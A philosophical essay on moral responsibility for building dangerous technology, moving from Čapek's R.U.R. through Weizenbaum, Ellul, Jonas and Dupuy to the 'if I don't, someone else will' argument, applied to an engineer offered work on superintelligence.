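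Busman has a point about the customers. Early in the play he mentions that factories without robots are going bankrupt, so a mill owner could say that refusing to buy them would have ruined him and changed nothing. The company could not say this, because it alone knew how to make robots, from a manuscript in Domin's safe that its scientists could not reproduce from memory. If the directors had stopped production, no more robots would have been made, whatever the demand.

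Dr Gall, the head of research, does confess. He secretly altered some of the robots to make them more like people, and he thinks this is why they came to hate their makers. Fabry, the technical director, asks whether he knew what might happen, and Gall says he had considered the possibility. So he had control over what he did and at least a general idea of the danger. Helena, now Domin's wife, protests that she had begged him to do it. Busman then offers to act as their advocate. He says people look for someone to blame because it consoles them. He gets Gall to say that he altered a few hundred robots at most, and calculates that this is one in a million, which has "practically no significance at all".

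Rubin calls this reasoning specious, because the characters know that one of the altered robots is a leader of the rebellion. Only one robot in a million was altered, but a revolt may need only one leader. Even if Busman was right that a revolt would have come anyway, Gall knowingly risked other people's lives without telling any of them, and they could fairly ask him why.

Alquist alone asks all the directors to take responsibility. He blames science, technology, Domin, himself and "all of us" for destroying mankind in the name of some magnificent idea. Including himself gives him some right to say this. According to Rubin, Alquist has felt uneasy for years and lays bricks to calm himself, but he has never left the company. His speech spreads the blame too widely. Science and technology cannot be held responsible, and if all the directors are to blame and Busman adds the customers, hardly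 anyone is left to ask who is responsible.

Writing in the London *Saturday Review* in 1923, Čapek maintained that Domin was right to say technology frees people from drudgery, Alquist to say it demoralises them, and Busman to say only industry can meet modern needs. They could all be right and still owe the world an explanation, because their claims don't settle what risks the directors were entitled to take. Rubin adds that Domin wants to be responsible for changing the human condition so that everyone else can be irresponsible. Rubin sees the same aim in later writers who look forward to a posthuman future.

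### Weizenbaum and the quiet conscience

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard excuses like Domin's from his own profession. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's remarks into questions. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) describes his astonishment when people hailed it as the beginning of automated psychotherapy. That surprise led Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage reprinted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*, he insisted that "in fact there are actors" and called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it removes responsibility from everyone who truly believes in it.

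A belief in inevitability can be comforting and still be true, but Weizenbaum (1972) had argued against inevitability itself four years earlier, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He took computer networks and speech recognition as examples. A speaker who called them inevitable either believed that society had already lost control of its technology or was relying on the "thoroughly immoral position" that someone else would do the work if he didn't. In both cases, Weizenbaum thought, the speaker had surrendered his humanity.

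He overlooked a more innocent possibility, that someone may simply predict that people will want a thing and choose to build it, as one might predict that a growing city will build a second bridge. The prediction may well be right, but it excuses nobody, because it is about what those people will choose to do.

The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and moral life, points out that some of those who call AI inevitable use a great deal of money and power to make sure of it. Its examples include Purdue University's decision to require AI competence for graduation. A believer in inevitability could reply, as Chrysippus might have, that the money and the graduation rules are fated along with the technology. But anyone who says this concedes Weizenbaum's point by identifying the people who bring the technology about.

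Weizenbaum argued that scientists should instead be modest in their claims, since laymen can judge computers only by what the profession and the press tell them. They should also make the failings of their systems plain. He noted that on 11 September 1971 a single programming error had destroyed 117 weather balloons, and that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He thought scientists should be slow to give advice and should limit the work they take on, and that each of them had to decide for himself.

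In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum described a university officer who had defended an unpopular policy by asking what good a moral stand would have done. Weizenbaum answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. He thought the courage to perform one was hardest to find in small matters, where people worry about their careers and what the powerful think of them. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a University of St Andrews lecture on the book, retells his story of some scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that opposing it on moral grounds was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

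Weizenbaum also thought scientists should reject two kinds of research. One was work that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The other was work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, considers this the weaker part of Weizenbaum's argument. He seems to be right, because other people cannot test a feeling of disgust, and Weizenbaum conceded that these judgements had moral force only for himself.

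Weizenbaum's later ban on work with unforeseeable side effects would also have stopped some of the best inventions in history, including the microscope, which he had used as an example in 1972. He wrote that nobody in the seventeenth century could have foreseen that it would lead to the germ theory of disease, help prepare the way for Darwin and weaken the authority of the Church.

Weizenbaum did not want anyone to enforce his list. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered a hostile review by one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He denied that he was against technology and wrote that people need neither experts nor a priesthood to tell them what is right. This leaves each scientist with a duty to decide but little guidance about how.

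### Ellul's account of technique

Angus admired the book but thought it had a gap, because Weizenbaum traces the power of the computer to human decisions without explaining why people make them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had already offered an explanation in 1954, in a book published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*.

Ellul wrote about what he called technique, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. It includes machines, but also advertising campaigns, filing systems and athletes' training schedules. He argued that technique had come to drive its own growth. Once measurement shows that one method is the most efficient, there is no real choice left to make. Each new method also creates problems and possibilities for other methods, so technique grows through countless small, unplanned improvements.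 He thought moral objections had no effect on this process, and quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle's remark that the atomic bomb was necessary because it was possible.

*Technology: Master or Servant?* explains that Ellul believed more technology could cure the individual problems that technology causes, including pollution. Successful remedies therefore do not refute him, because he objected to technological reason itself, and each remedy expands its role.

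Ellul could therefore agree with Weizenbaum that there are actors, but he thought they nearly always make the same decisions, because people who use less efficient methods lose to people who use more efficient ones. By the formal test for fatalism, an outcome might be fated for each technician separately but not for all of them together. If that is true of superintelligence, an engineer who refuses to work on it will make no difference by herself, and Weizenbaum's appeal to individual courage will not stop it.

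But a method is efficient only relative to a goal. Čapek's robots were the cheapest way to grow wheat and a very bad way to keep farm workers employed, and somebody had to decide which goal mattered more, because that can't be settled by measurement. People had usually decided what to measure before they reached the choice that Ellul saw as automatic.

Ellul did not offer his theory as an excuse either. In a foreword to the American edition, he denied being a fatalist and wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people saw the danger and determined to change course. Weizenbaum admitted in 1972 that large computer systems can become so complicated and so necessary that nobody can change them or do without them. The two men's views were closer than their slogans suggest, since both imply that people have the most control over a technology before they depend on it, and that those who choose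 early therefore bear the most responsibility.

### Jonas and the reach of modern power

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who taught at the New School in New York, thought modern technology had created a kind of responsibility that earlier moral philosophers had never described. He argued this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. He had set out the book's opening argument several years earlier.

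*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) begins with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. The earth that men plough year after year is "deathless" and unwearied, and their nets could never empty the sea. In Jonas's account, nature took care of itself, so morality concerned what people did to each other, mostly to those living nearby at the same time. Anyone of good will could know enough to act well, and nobody held the agent responsible if a well-considered act had bad effects long afterwards.

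Jonas thought this was reasonable while human power was small. Now people can damage the whole biosphere, often irreversibly. The effects also accumulate, so each generation acts in a world its predecessors have changed, where past experience is of little use. Knowledge becomes a duty, but people's ability to predict lags behind their ability to act. Jonas considered this gap itself morally important, and in *Philosophical Essays* he called ignorance of the ultimate consequences "a reason for responsible restraint".

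This helps with a problem that theories of culpable ignorance leave open. The engineer cannot look up how a superintelligence will behave. For Jonas, her ignorance is a reason to hold back now, whether or not it might excuse her later.

Jonas exaggerated when he said that all previous ethics had been confined to the present. Henry Sidgwick had written in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view. But Jonas, unlike Sidgwick, was thinking of a generation that could end the human race.

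Jonas worded his new imperative in several ways. The plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." Another version requires the effects of an action to be compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life". The word "genuine" makes this a stronger demand. Jonas would not have been satisfied if humanity survived as the contented dependants of its machines.

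Jonas contrasted his imperative with Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as universal law. Kant's test is whether a person can will this without contradicting herself. Jonas saw that a generation could decide to live splendidly and leave nothing for its successors without contradicting itself, however terrible that decision might be. Kant also asked an individual to imagine everyone acting as she does, whereas Jonas was concerned with the real effects of what very many people do together. He therefore addressed his imperative to public policy rather than private conduct.

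A government could learn more from Jonas than an engineer could, because he writes that "it is the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed that matters here". But no one speaks for an aggregate unless particular people accept that duty, so Weizenbaum's insistence on individual decisions usefully supplements Jonas.

### A duty that nobody can return

Duties are usually mutual, as when people keep their promises and expect others to do the same. Future people can do nothing for anyone alive today, and those who may never exist can't claim a right to exist. Jonas needed an example of a duty that doesn't depend on getting anything back, and he found it in the duty of parents to their children.

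Jonas wrote that a newborn baby's breathing is enough to show the people around it that they ought to look after it, even though it has made no agreement with anyone and can offer nothing in return. "Look and you know," he said to anyone who asked for proof. A parent's responsibility covers the child's whole life and continues without a break, and its aim is a future in which the child no longer needs it. Jonas thought a statesman's responsibility for his country resembled a parent's in these respects.

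The example of the baby shows that a duty can run in only one direction, but it works less well as a model of duties to the distant future. The baby already exists, usually because of its parents' actions, whereas the people of the year 3000 will never exist unless others decide to have children. Jonas knew this, and held that the duty to make sure there are human beings in the future is owed to what he called the idea of Man rather than to those human beings. The example of the baby cannot establish a duty of that kind.

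Parents also decide what is good for small children without asking them. Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices he thought necessary, and he discussed at some length whether a well-intentioned tyranny would do better. Tyranny would be a poor way to meet a duty to give reasons, because the people a tyrant protects cannot question him, and they might well disagree with him about which dangers are real.

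To support the duty that there should be human beings at all, Jonas turned to biology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living things have purposes. Even a simple organism feeds itself and resists death, so it is not indifferent to whether it exists.
2. It is good in itself that there are beings with purposes, and better than a world without any.
3. Human beings have purposes in the fullest degree, and only they can take responsibility for others.
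4. So human beings ought to make sure that their kind continues.

The second step is hard to defend, because a creature's struggle to live shows that its life matters to it, but not that anyone else should care. Plague bacteria also feed themselves and resist death, and doctors kill them without guilt. Jonas answered that philosophers who refuse to derive values from facts have already assumed that nature contains no values, which is itself a metaphysical belief. This is fair, but it shows only that his opponents have not proved their view. In a later lecture he admitted that he could offer only rational grounds for an option that a thoughtful person might find persuasive.

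Even if the second step is sound, it may not lead to the conclusion Jonas wanted. If human beings matter because they can take responsibility, a machine that could also take responsibility would seem to matter for the same reason, and the argument would give no reason to prefer people to such successors. He could insist that only human responsibility counts, but nothing in the nature of living things obviously supports that.

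Most of what Jonas wanted to forbid is wrong for simpler reasons than the ones he gave. A machine that killed everyone would kill people who are alive now and never agreed to the risk. They could reasonably reject being exposed to it, which is enough to make exposing them wrong on Scanlon's account. Jonas's metaphysics is needed only if humanity ends without anyone being wronged, for instance because every couple freely decides to have no children.

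### Bad forecasts and the stake

Jonas also proposed that when experts disagree about what a powerful technology will do, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He reasoned that there are many more ways to ruin a large undertaking than to get it right. Evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds in small steps, but technology takes large steps and may not be able to. And although people are free when they take the first step, the process they have started may then carry them along. He also thought people could learn from fear, because they often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it. He therefore considered it a duty to imagine the distant harm and to let it frighten them.

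From this Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Lesser risks to other people's interests are unavoidable, since nearly every action carries some. In his view, a person may perhaps gamble with his own life, but humanity has no right to commit suicide, and no statesman has a right to risk humanity's existence on everyone's behalf.

Someone who weighs expected gains and losses would disagree. If p is the chance of a loss L, and G is the gain if all goes well, she would take the bet whenever

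(1 − p)G > pL.

If a loss is finite and not certain, a large enough possible gain will outweigh it in expected value. Domin promised a very large gain, the end of poverty and work. Jonas's ban means that no gain is large enough when the possible loss is humanity itself. He allowed one kind of exception. A leader may risk everything his people have in order to save them from a supreme evil, as in war, but never merely to make a good life better.

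Jonas's rule works well against Domin but is harder to apply when refusing is also dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a machine carries a 2% chance of human extinction and not building it carries a 3% chance, because only the machine could stop some future plague. If Jonas's ban covers any choice that leaves humanity at risk, it forbids both options. Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that there are risks on all sides and that a principle forbidding every risk also forbids inaction.

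A defender of Jonas could read the ban as telling people to make extinction as unlikely as they can. That avoids the paralysis, but in this example it favours building the machine. If the chance of plague were only 1%, it would favour refusing. The rule would no longer be biased against new technology, and its answer would depend entirely on the kind of estimates Jonas thought people could not make. His exception for supreme evils has a similar weakness, since any company can describe its product as the only defence against something worse.

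Some of the rule survives, since it still counts against anyone who risks extinction for comfort, wealth or glory. It also requires anyone who claims the exception to show that the other danger is real, that it is at least as bad, and that nothing less risky would prevent it. The mere possibility of disaster cannot be enough on either side, because people can imagine how almost any invention, or its absence, might lead to one.

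### Dupuy and the fated catastrophe

Jonas hoped that people would act once they had vividly imagined a catastrophe. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks this is too optimistic. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argues that people often know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it. It seems impossible until it happens, and then it seems to have been possible all along. He thinks people will do nothing as long as they see the disaster as one possibility among others, so he proposes that they regard it as their fate in order to avert it.

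Dupuy illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders about Noah, who is tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds. He dresses in mourning and goes into the street. When people ask who has died, he tells them they have, and that the disaster happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy will become false.

The obvious objection is that the proposal contradicts itself. If people believe the forecast and prevent the disaster, the forecast was false, whereas if it was true, they could not have prevented the disaster. If the disaster was fated, the carpenter had no reason to come.

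Dupuy replies that people ordinarily deliberate as if the future were a set of branches, but that they can also think of it as a single fixed point to which they are already reacting. French economic planners once worked this way. They tried to publish a picture of the economy attractive enough to want and believable enough that firms would act to bring it about. People who believe a forecast of doom tend to act to prevent it, so Dupuy adds that the catastrophe remains in the future as something an accident could still bring about. He thinks nuclear deterrence has worked like this, with leaders behaving carefully because they feared that a crisis might destroy everyone whatever they intended.

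A simple model shows how much this qualification achieves. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if everyone feels safe and falls linearly to 10% as people become certain of disaster. If people believe the chance is q, the real chance is 0.5 − 0.4q. A forecast stays true after people believe it only if q = 0.5 − 0.4q, which gives a q of about 0.36. So a coherent forecast is possible, but it is one of serious risk rather than certain disaster. A prophet who convinced people that disaster was certain would do more good, since the real chance would drop to 10%, but his forecast would be false.

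Dupuy's proposal is therefore coherent if it asks people to treat the catastrophe as a constant danger. But they cannot consistently believe both that it will certainly happen and that they will stop it. They might pretend to believe it is certain, but pretending is unlikely to frighten people who stayed calm when they learned the facts.

Jonas had managed without any of this. He wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and that it would be very unjust to mock them afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He meant a warning about what will happen if people carry on as they are, and such a warning does not become false if they listen and change course. Dupuy believes conditional warnings are too weak to move anyone, which may be true. But an announcement of certain doom could easily have the wrong effect. The carpenter went to help Noah, but an engineer who believed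 catastrophe was certain might decide she may as well take the job.

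## "If I do not, someone else will": the argument since 1969

The recruiter has not told the engineer that catastrophe is certain. His remark requires only that somebody else wants the job. In full, the argument he is offering her runs like this:

1. If I turn the job down, someone else will take it and do the same work.
2. So the result will be the same whether or not I take it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the result worse than it would otherwise have been.
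4. So I do no wrong by taking the job.

The first two lines are about the job market, and the third is about morality. People who use the argument usually leave out the third line and treat "the result would be the same" as if it meant "I did no wrong".

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) considers a scientist who defends his work on chemical and biological weapons by saying that someone else would do it if he did not. Glover observed that if this defence works for the scientist, it works for nearly everyone, because somebody will always be willing to become a hired killer or a police torturer. It also implies that the more people are willing to do something terrible, the less wrong any of them does, since each can point to the others. Glover still thought the argument very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

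### A reason or an excuse

If the engineer uses the argument years later as an excuse, rather than now as a reason to sign, she admits that she should not have signed but asks people not to blame her for something that would have happened anyway.

The excuse sounds like "I had no choice" or "It was unavoidable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), people who say such things are, on a natural reading, relying on the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they had an alternative. Hardly any philosophers doubted this principle until Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that it is false.

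Frankfurt began with a man, Jones, who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Frankfurt thought that if Jones acts on his earlier decision and the threat plays no part, it does not excuse him. A critic could reply that Jones might still have defied the threat, so Frankfurt changed the story. In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to do something and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

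Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt argues that this is because Black's readiness played no part in what Jones did. Jones would have acted in the same way and for the same reasons without him. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it "only because he could not have done otherwise".

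Some philosophers reply that Jones still has a small alternative. Black needs some warning that Jones is about to decide the other way, such as a moment of hesitation, and whether Jones hesitates is up to him. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls this the "flicker of freedom" response. The engineer has a much larger alternative. Even if the recruiter is right that she can't change the result, she can refuse, and nobody will interfere with her brain to stop her. So if Jones is responsible for an act he could not avoid, she can hardly escape responsibility for one she could easily have avoided.

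Frankfurt's point about idle backups also applies to the engineer. The other candidate, like Black, never does anything. Suppose she signed because the work fascinated her, and would have signed even if nobody else had applied. Then the other candidate does not help explain why she signed, and she can't use him as an excuse.

But suppose the engineer signed only because someone else would have if she had refused. The other candidate was then part of her reason, and Frankfurt's example does not show whether that reason was a good one. Frankfurt held that Jones is as responsible with Black in the background as without him, but that responsibility could bring praise or blame. An engineer who maintains that signing was harmless is claiming there is nothing to excuse. Frankfurt was also writing about responsibility for acts, which leaves open whether someone is responsible for a result that others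 would have brought about in her place.

### George and his replacement

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of the argument in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. He has poor health and small children. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will probably go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research faster.

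This is stronger than what the recruiter told the engineer. If the older chemist is right, the result will be worse if George refuses, so someone who judges acts only by their results must conclude that George should take the job. Williams objected to the idea behind this conclusion, which he called negative responsibility. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes it as the view that it makes no moral difference whether a person causes something or merely fails to prevent it. On that view, George would be responsible for the extra weapons his rival makes if he refused the job. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises the complaint as the claim that utilitarianism makes people responsible for too much, including what other people do.

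So the view that makes the replaceability argument most persuasive is also demanding. An engineer who accepts it can't say the project has nothing to do with her, because she has to answer for what follows whether or not she joins.

Williams's other objection concerned integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of the commitments that make his life his own. If he had to drop it whenever other people's behaviour changed which choice had the best overall outcome, Williams thought, he would become a mere channel between everyone's projects and that outcome.

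Glover was more sympathetic to calculating consequences but thought that people usually left some out. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may find more useful work, whereas the person who gets the job instead might never have looked for any. His refusal may make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. It also leaves him free to campaign against the research, which he could not do while working on it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly will have to deceive his employers every day, and Glover doubted that anyone can keep so much dishonesty from affecting the rest of his life.

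Glover admitted that these side effects will not always be decisive. They might not be if the scientist has little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work. George is close to that position, but the engineer lives comfortably and could probably find other work.

Glover also described what he called spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals might spread among engineers in a similar way. A second candidate might happily take a job that one stranger had declined, but hesitate if the five people he most admired had declined it too. Nobody can predict where such a spiral will start, but the recruiter assumes in the first premise that none will.

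### Shares of a joint harm

Someone who loses the argument about replacement often falls back on the weaker claim that her own part is too small to matter. Glover answered this claim with a story about beans.

A hundred armed bandits come down to a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The following week they plan to do it again but have begun to feel guilty. One of them points out that each bowl contains a hundred beans and that nobody would notice the loss of one. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The bandits still go home with 10,000 beans and the villagers still go hungry, but every bandit can now claim that he did no noticeable harm to anyone.

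Glover proposed a principle of divisibility to avoid this conclusion. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of that harm. He limited the principle to harms that are a matter of degree, such as hunger or a power cut that lasts a little longer each time someone turns on a heater. He thought elections were different because a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that doesn't change the result has no share in it. Releasing a dangerous machine is like an election in this respect, since either somebody releases it or nobody does.

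In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to divide up a result in this way at all. In his example, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and four people on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. Four people are already going to do this. If I join them, my share of the rescue is a fifth of a hundred lives, or twenty. If I go elsewhere, I can save ten people by myself. If I count shares, I should join the others, but then the ten people die, and the hundred would have been saved without me. Parfit concluded that I should ask how many people will live under each choice.

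The recruiter wants the engineer to ask this question, but Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot me at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed me. Each can truthfully say that I would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, so Parfit held that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

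In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked me into drinking a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save your life, but only in a way that will kill me immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, and that X is the real murderer. An engineer who is sure that a disaster is coming might compare herself to Y, but the comparison holds only if her joining would do some great good, as Y's act does, and earning a salary would not be enough.

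Parfit then had to explain who belongs to the group that does the harm. He suggested that it is the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This gives the right answer about X and Y, who both fired. It works badly for the engineer, because if the whole staff had refused, other people would have taken their places. The smallest group would have to include all those willing substitutes, who never started the work and so harmed nobody.

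Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but found his three main arguments for this highly questionable. Parfit admitted in 1986 that his account of group membership left out some of the acts he most wanted to condemn. His verdict on X and Y still seems right, and it is enough to show that the recruiter's third premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes the result worse, is false as it stands.

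### When no single act seems to matter

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tried to defend the idea that people should look only at the difference their own acts make. He thought most acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one.

His main example is buying a chicken, on the assumption that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. A butcher does not order a new bird every time he sells one. Perhaps he orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many people will buy chickens that day has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is an exact multiple of 25, in which case one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. The expected effect of her purchase is

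(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion. She will probably make no difference, but she should still not buy the chicken.

Kagan conceded that, side effects apart, a consequentialist has no objection to someone buying a chicken if she knows that her purchase will do no harm. Suppose the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption telephone a shopper with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. Her purchase would be the 67th, which can't affect the number of crates.

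Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, doubts that ordinary buyers are as ignorant as Kagan's calculation requires. Real supply chains have a lot of slack, because shops throw food away and wholesalers smooth out small changes in demand. If an order contains n items, one buyer's chance of affecting production may therefore be far below 1 in n. A long list of qualified applicants could give an AI company the same kind of slack.

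Kagan had more trouble with a case he adapted from Parfit. A thousand people each control one switch on a machine that gives electric shocks to a victim. Each switch adds so little current that the victim can't feel the difference, but when all of them are on he is in agony. No switch seems to have even a small chance of making him feel worse. Kagan answered that such a case is impossible. If the victim is asked after each switch whether he is in pain, he will say no at the beginning and yes at the end. His answer must change at some point, so at least one switch made a difference he could feel.

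Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year. She thought he had overlooked the vagueness of words like "pain". If a man loses his hairs one at a time, people who are repeatedly asked whether he is bald will at some point switch from no to yes, but it doesn't follow that any one hair made him bald. Similarly, the victim, when repeatedly asked about his pain, may switch from no to yes at a point where he feels nothing new. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post defending consequentialism, argues that these cases seem puzzling only because people misdescribe them, and that either many of the acts each do a very small harm or a few of them do a large one.

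The engineer can leave this dispute unsettled, because the death of everyone on earth would clearly be noticeable. Her case is more like the butcher's. Kagan's concession matters more to her, because the recruiter, like the Friends of Chicken Consumption, says he knows what will happen if she refuses. Unlike them, he has offered her no proof, and he has a reason to persuade her because he is trying to fill a vacancy.

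### The engineer's numbers

Suppose that the machine, if somebody released it recklessly, would have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Suppose also that the engineer's joining would raise the chance of a reckless release by 0.01 percentage points, because the project would go a little faster with her than without her. The expected toll of her joining is then

0.0001 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 deaths.

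There is no future in which 80,000 people die. Almost certainly her signature will cost no lives, but there is one chance in 100,000 that it will cost all of them, and 80,000 is the average. (It counts only people who are already alive, which avoids the puzzle of whether anyone can harm people who would not otherwise have existed.)

The engineer might think one chance in 100,000 is too small to worry about. Parfit called this a mistake too. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignored any risk of one in a million. If a reactor had many parts, each with that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there were many reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. He thought people could usually ignore tiny chances, but not when the harm would affect an enormous number of people or when people would run the same risk again and again. Her risk of one in 100,000 is ten times that of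 the nuclear engineers' example, and it threatens everybody.

So far the calculation compares her joining with an empty desk. The recruiter says that the desk will not be empty. Suppose that the chance of a reckless release is 1% if she joins. The effect of her joining then depends on what would have happened otherwise:

| If she refuses | Chance of a reckless release without her | Change in expected deaths if she joins |
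|---|---|---|
| The post stays empty | 0.99% | +80,000 |
| An equally careful engineer takes it | 1.00% | 0 |
| A more careless engineer takes it | 1.03% | −240,000 |

In the last row she saves 240,000 lives on average by taking the job, and an engineer who believed this could be proud of signing. The recruiter's argument relies only on the middle row, but it works only if that row is certain to apply. If someone else will only probably do the job, the expected harm of her joining is smaller but still there. With a 90% chance that an equally careful engineer would replace her and a 10% chance that the post would stay empty, her joining still adds 8,000 expected deaths.

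If the only other candidate is the careless one, she has to estimate how likely he is to get the job. With these numbers, joining saves lives on average if his chance is above 25% and leads to more deaths if it is below. The figures are invented, and no real engineer could measure a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point. A small error could make joining seem to save lives when it would lead to more deaths, and someone who wants the job will easily make that error.

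But she can look for evidence, and other people can ask to see it. She can check how many qualified people applied and how long similar posts have stayed empty. If the company is offering her far more than its usual salary, it presumably doesn't think the next person on the list is as good. She can also ask why she believes the other candidate is careless, and where he will go if she takes his place. If he joins a rival laboratory with the same ambitions, she may only have moved the carelessness there. AI companies that use the argument about their competitors face much the same questions.

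Her justification also depends on what she did after she joined. Displacing a careless colleague helps only if she is more careful than he would have been in ways that affect the release. If she has no say in the release, or has one and keeps quiet to protect her bonus, her justification no longer holds.

Even good evidence about one vacancy may not be enough. Suppose everyone would be safest if all the qualified engineers refused, but one careful engineer refusing alone would be worse than all of them joining. If the others are joining, each engineer does best by joining too, and together they produce a result none of them wanted. Parfit thought a person in this position should ask whether her group could do better, and should persuade the others if she could. The engineer has a week, and could spend some of it calling the people who would otherwise replace her.

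### Taking part

Many people think this calculation is irrelevant. They would not work as a torturer even if they were sure their replacement would be crueller. Christopher Kutz, whose example of the Dresden bombers depends on each pilot's intention to take part, offers one explanation. On his view, people who intend to do their part in a joint project are each an author of what the project does. Each can say "We did it", whether or not any one of them made a difference.

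Kutz's theory applies less easily to harms that do not come from a joint project. Drivers collectively warm the climate, for example, but they are not trying to do anything together. A company building a superintelligence is fully a joint project with a stated aim, and the engineer would be signing a contract to advance it.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky doubts that sharing in the authorship of a harm is enough to make an act wrong. She uses Kutz's example of two friends on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other spreads the blanket on a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The first friend may owe the gardener an apology, because it was his picnic too, but he did nothing wrong. Kutz could answer that the friend had no reason to expect any damage, whereas someone who joins a harmful project does. Nefsky then asks why shared authorship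 should make a person's act wrong if that person knew in advance that the act would change nothing. She thinks a satisfactory answer would have to show that the act could play a significant part in bringing about the harm.

The engineer's act could play such a part. When a gunman kills somebody while a second gunman waits round the corner, the first gunman, not the second, caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway. Similarly, if the engineer writes the training code, the machine runs on her code, not the code another applicant would have written. Katz likewise argues that a shopper's purchase can contribute to a wrong without making any difference to it, though he grants that a contribution so small leaves open whether the shopper must avoid it. Walsh accepts that individuals can contribute to change, but denies that this is enough to oblige them to alter their behaviour.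 An engineer's contribution would be much larger than a shopper's, and she would make it every working day.

Williams's appeal to integrity gives a different reason for refusing, one that depends more on the person's own convictions. George firmly opposes chemical weapons, while the engineer has doubts about superintelligence but has also been fascinated by it since childhood. She could refuse the job without betraying that fascination in any way that should trouble her, but it is unclear that she would betray herself by accepting. The argument relies on convictions a person already has, so it gives people who have never formed any the least reason to refuse.

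Glover thought that appeals like Williams's could become selfish, because other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong himself. He named the attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. In another of Williams's examples, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. Glover would admire a man who said he simply couldn't do it, though he would think the man mistaken. He would think much less of a man who cited an article by Williams and said he must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die.

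Williams himself had thought that Jim should probably accept. In his later essay on the subject, he replied that the charge of moral self-indulgence applies only to someone thinking about his own virtue. A man who refuses to kill because of what killing does to the victim is not thinking about himself, even if other people praise his integrity afterwards.

The same distinction applies to the engineer if she refuses and the careless candidate gets the job. People he puts in danger could fairly ask her why she let him have the job. She would have little to say to them if she had only wanted to keep her record clean. But if she had looked into the job and found that she could not have made the release any safer by taking it, she could show them what she had found and tell them that she would not help put them at risk.

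## Posthuman successors as destiny, from 1988

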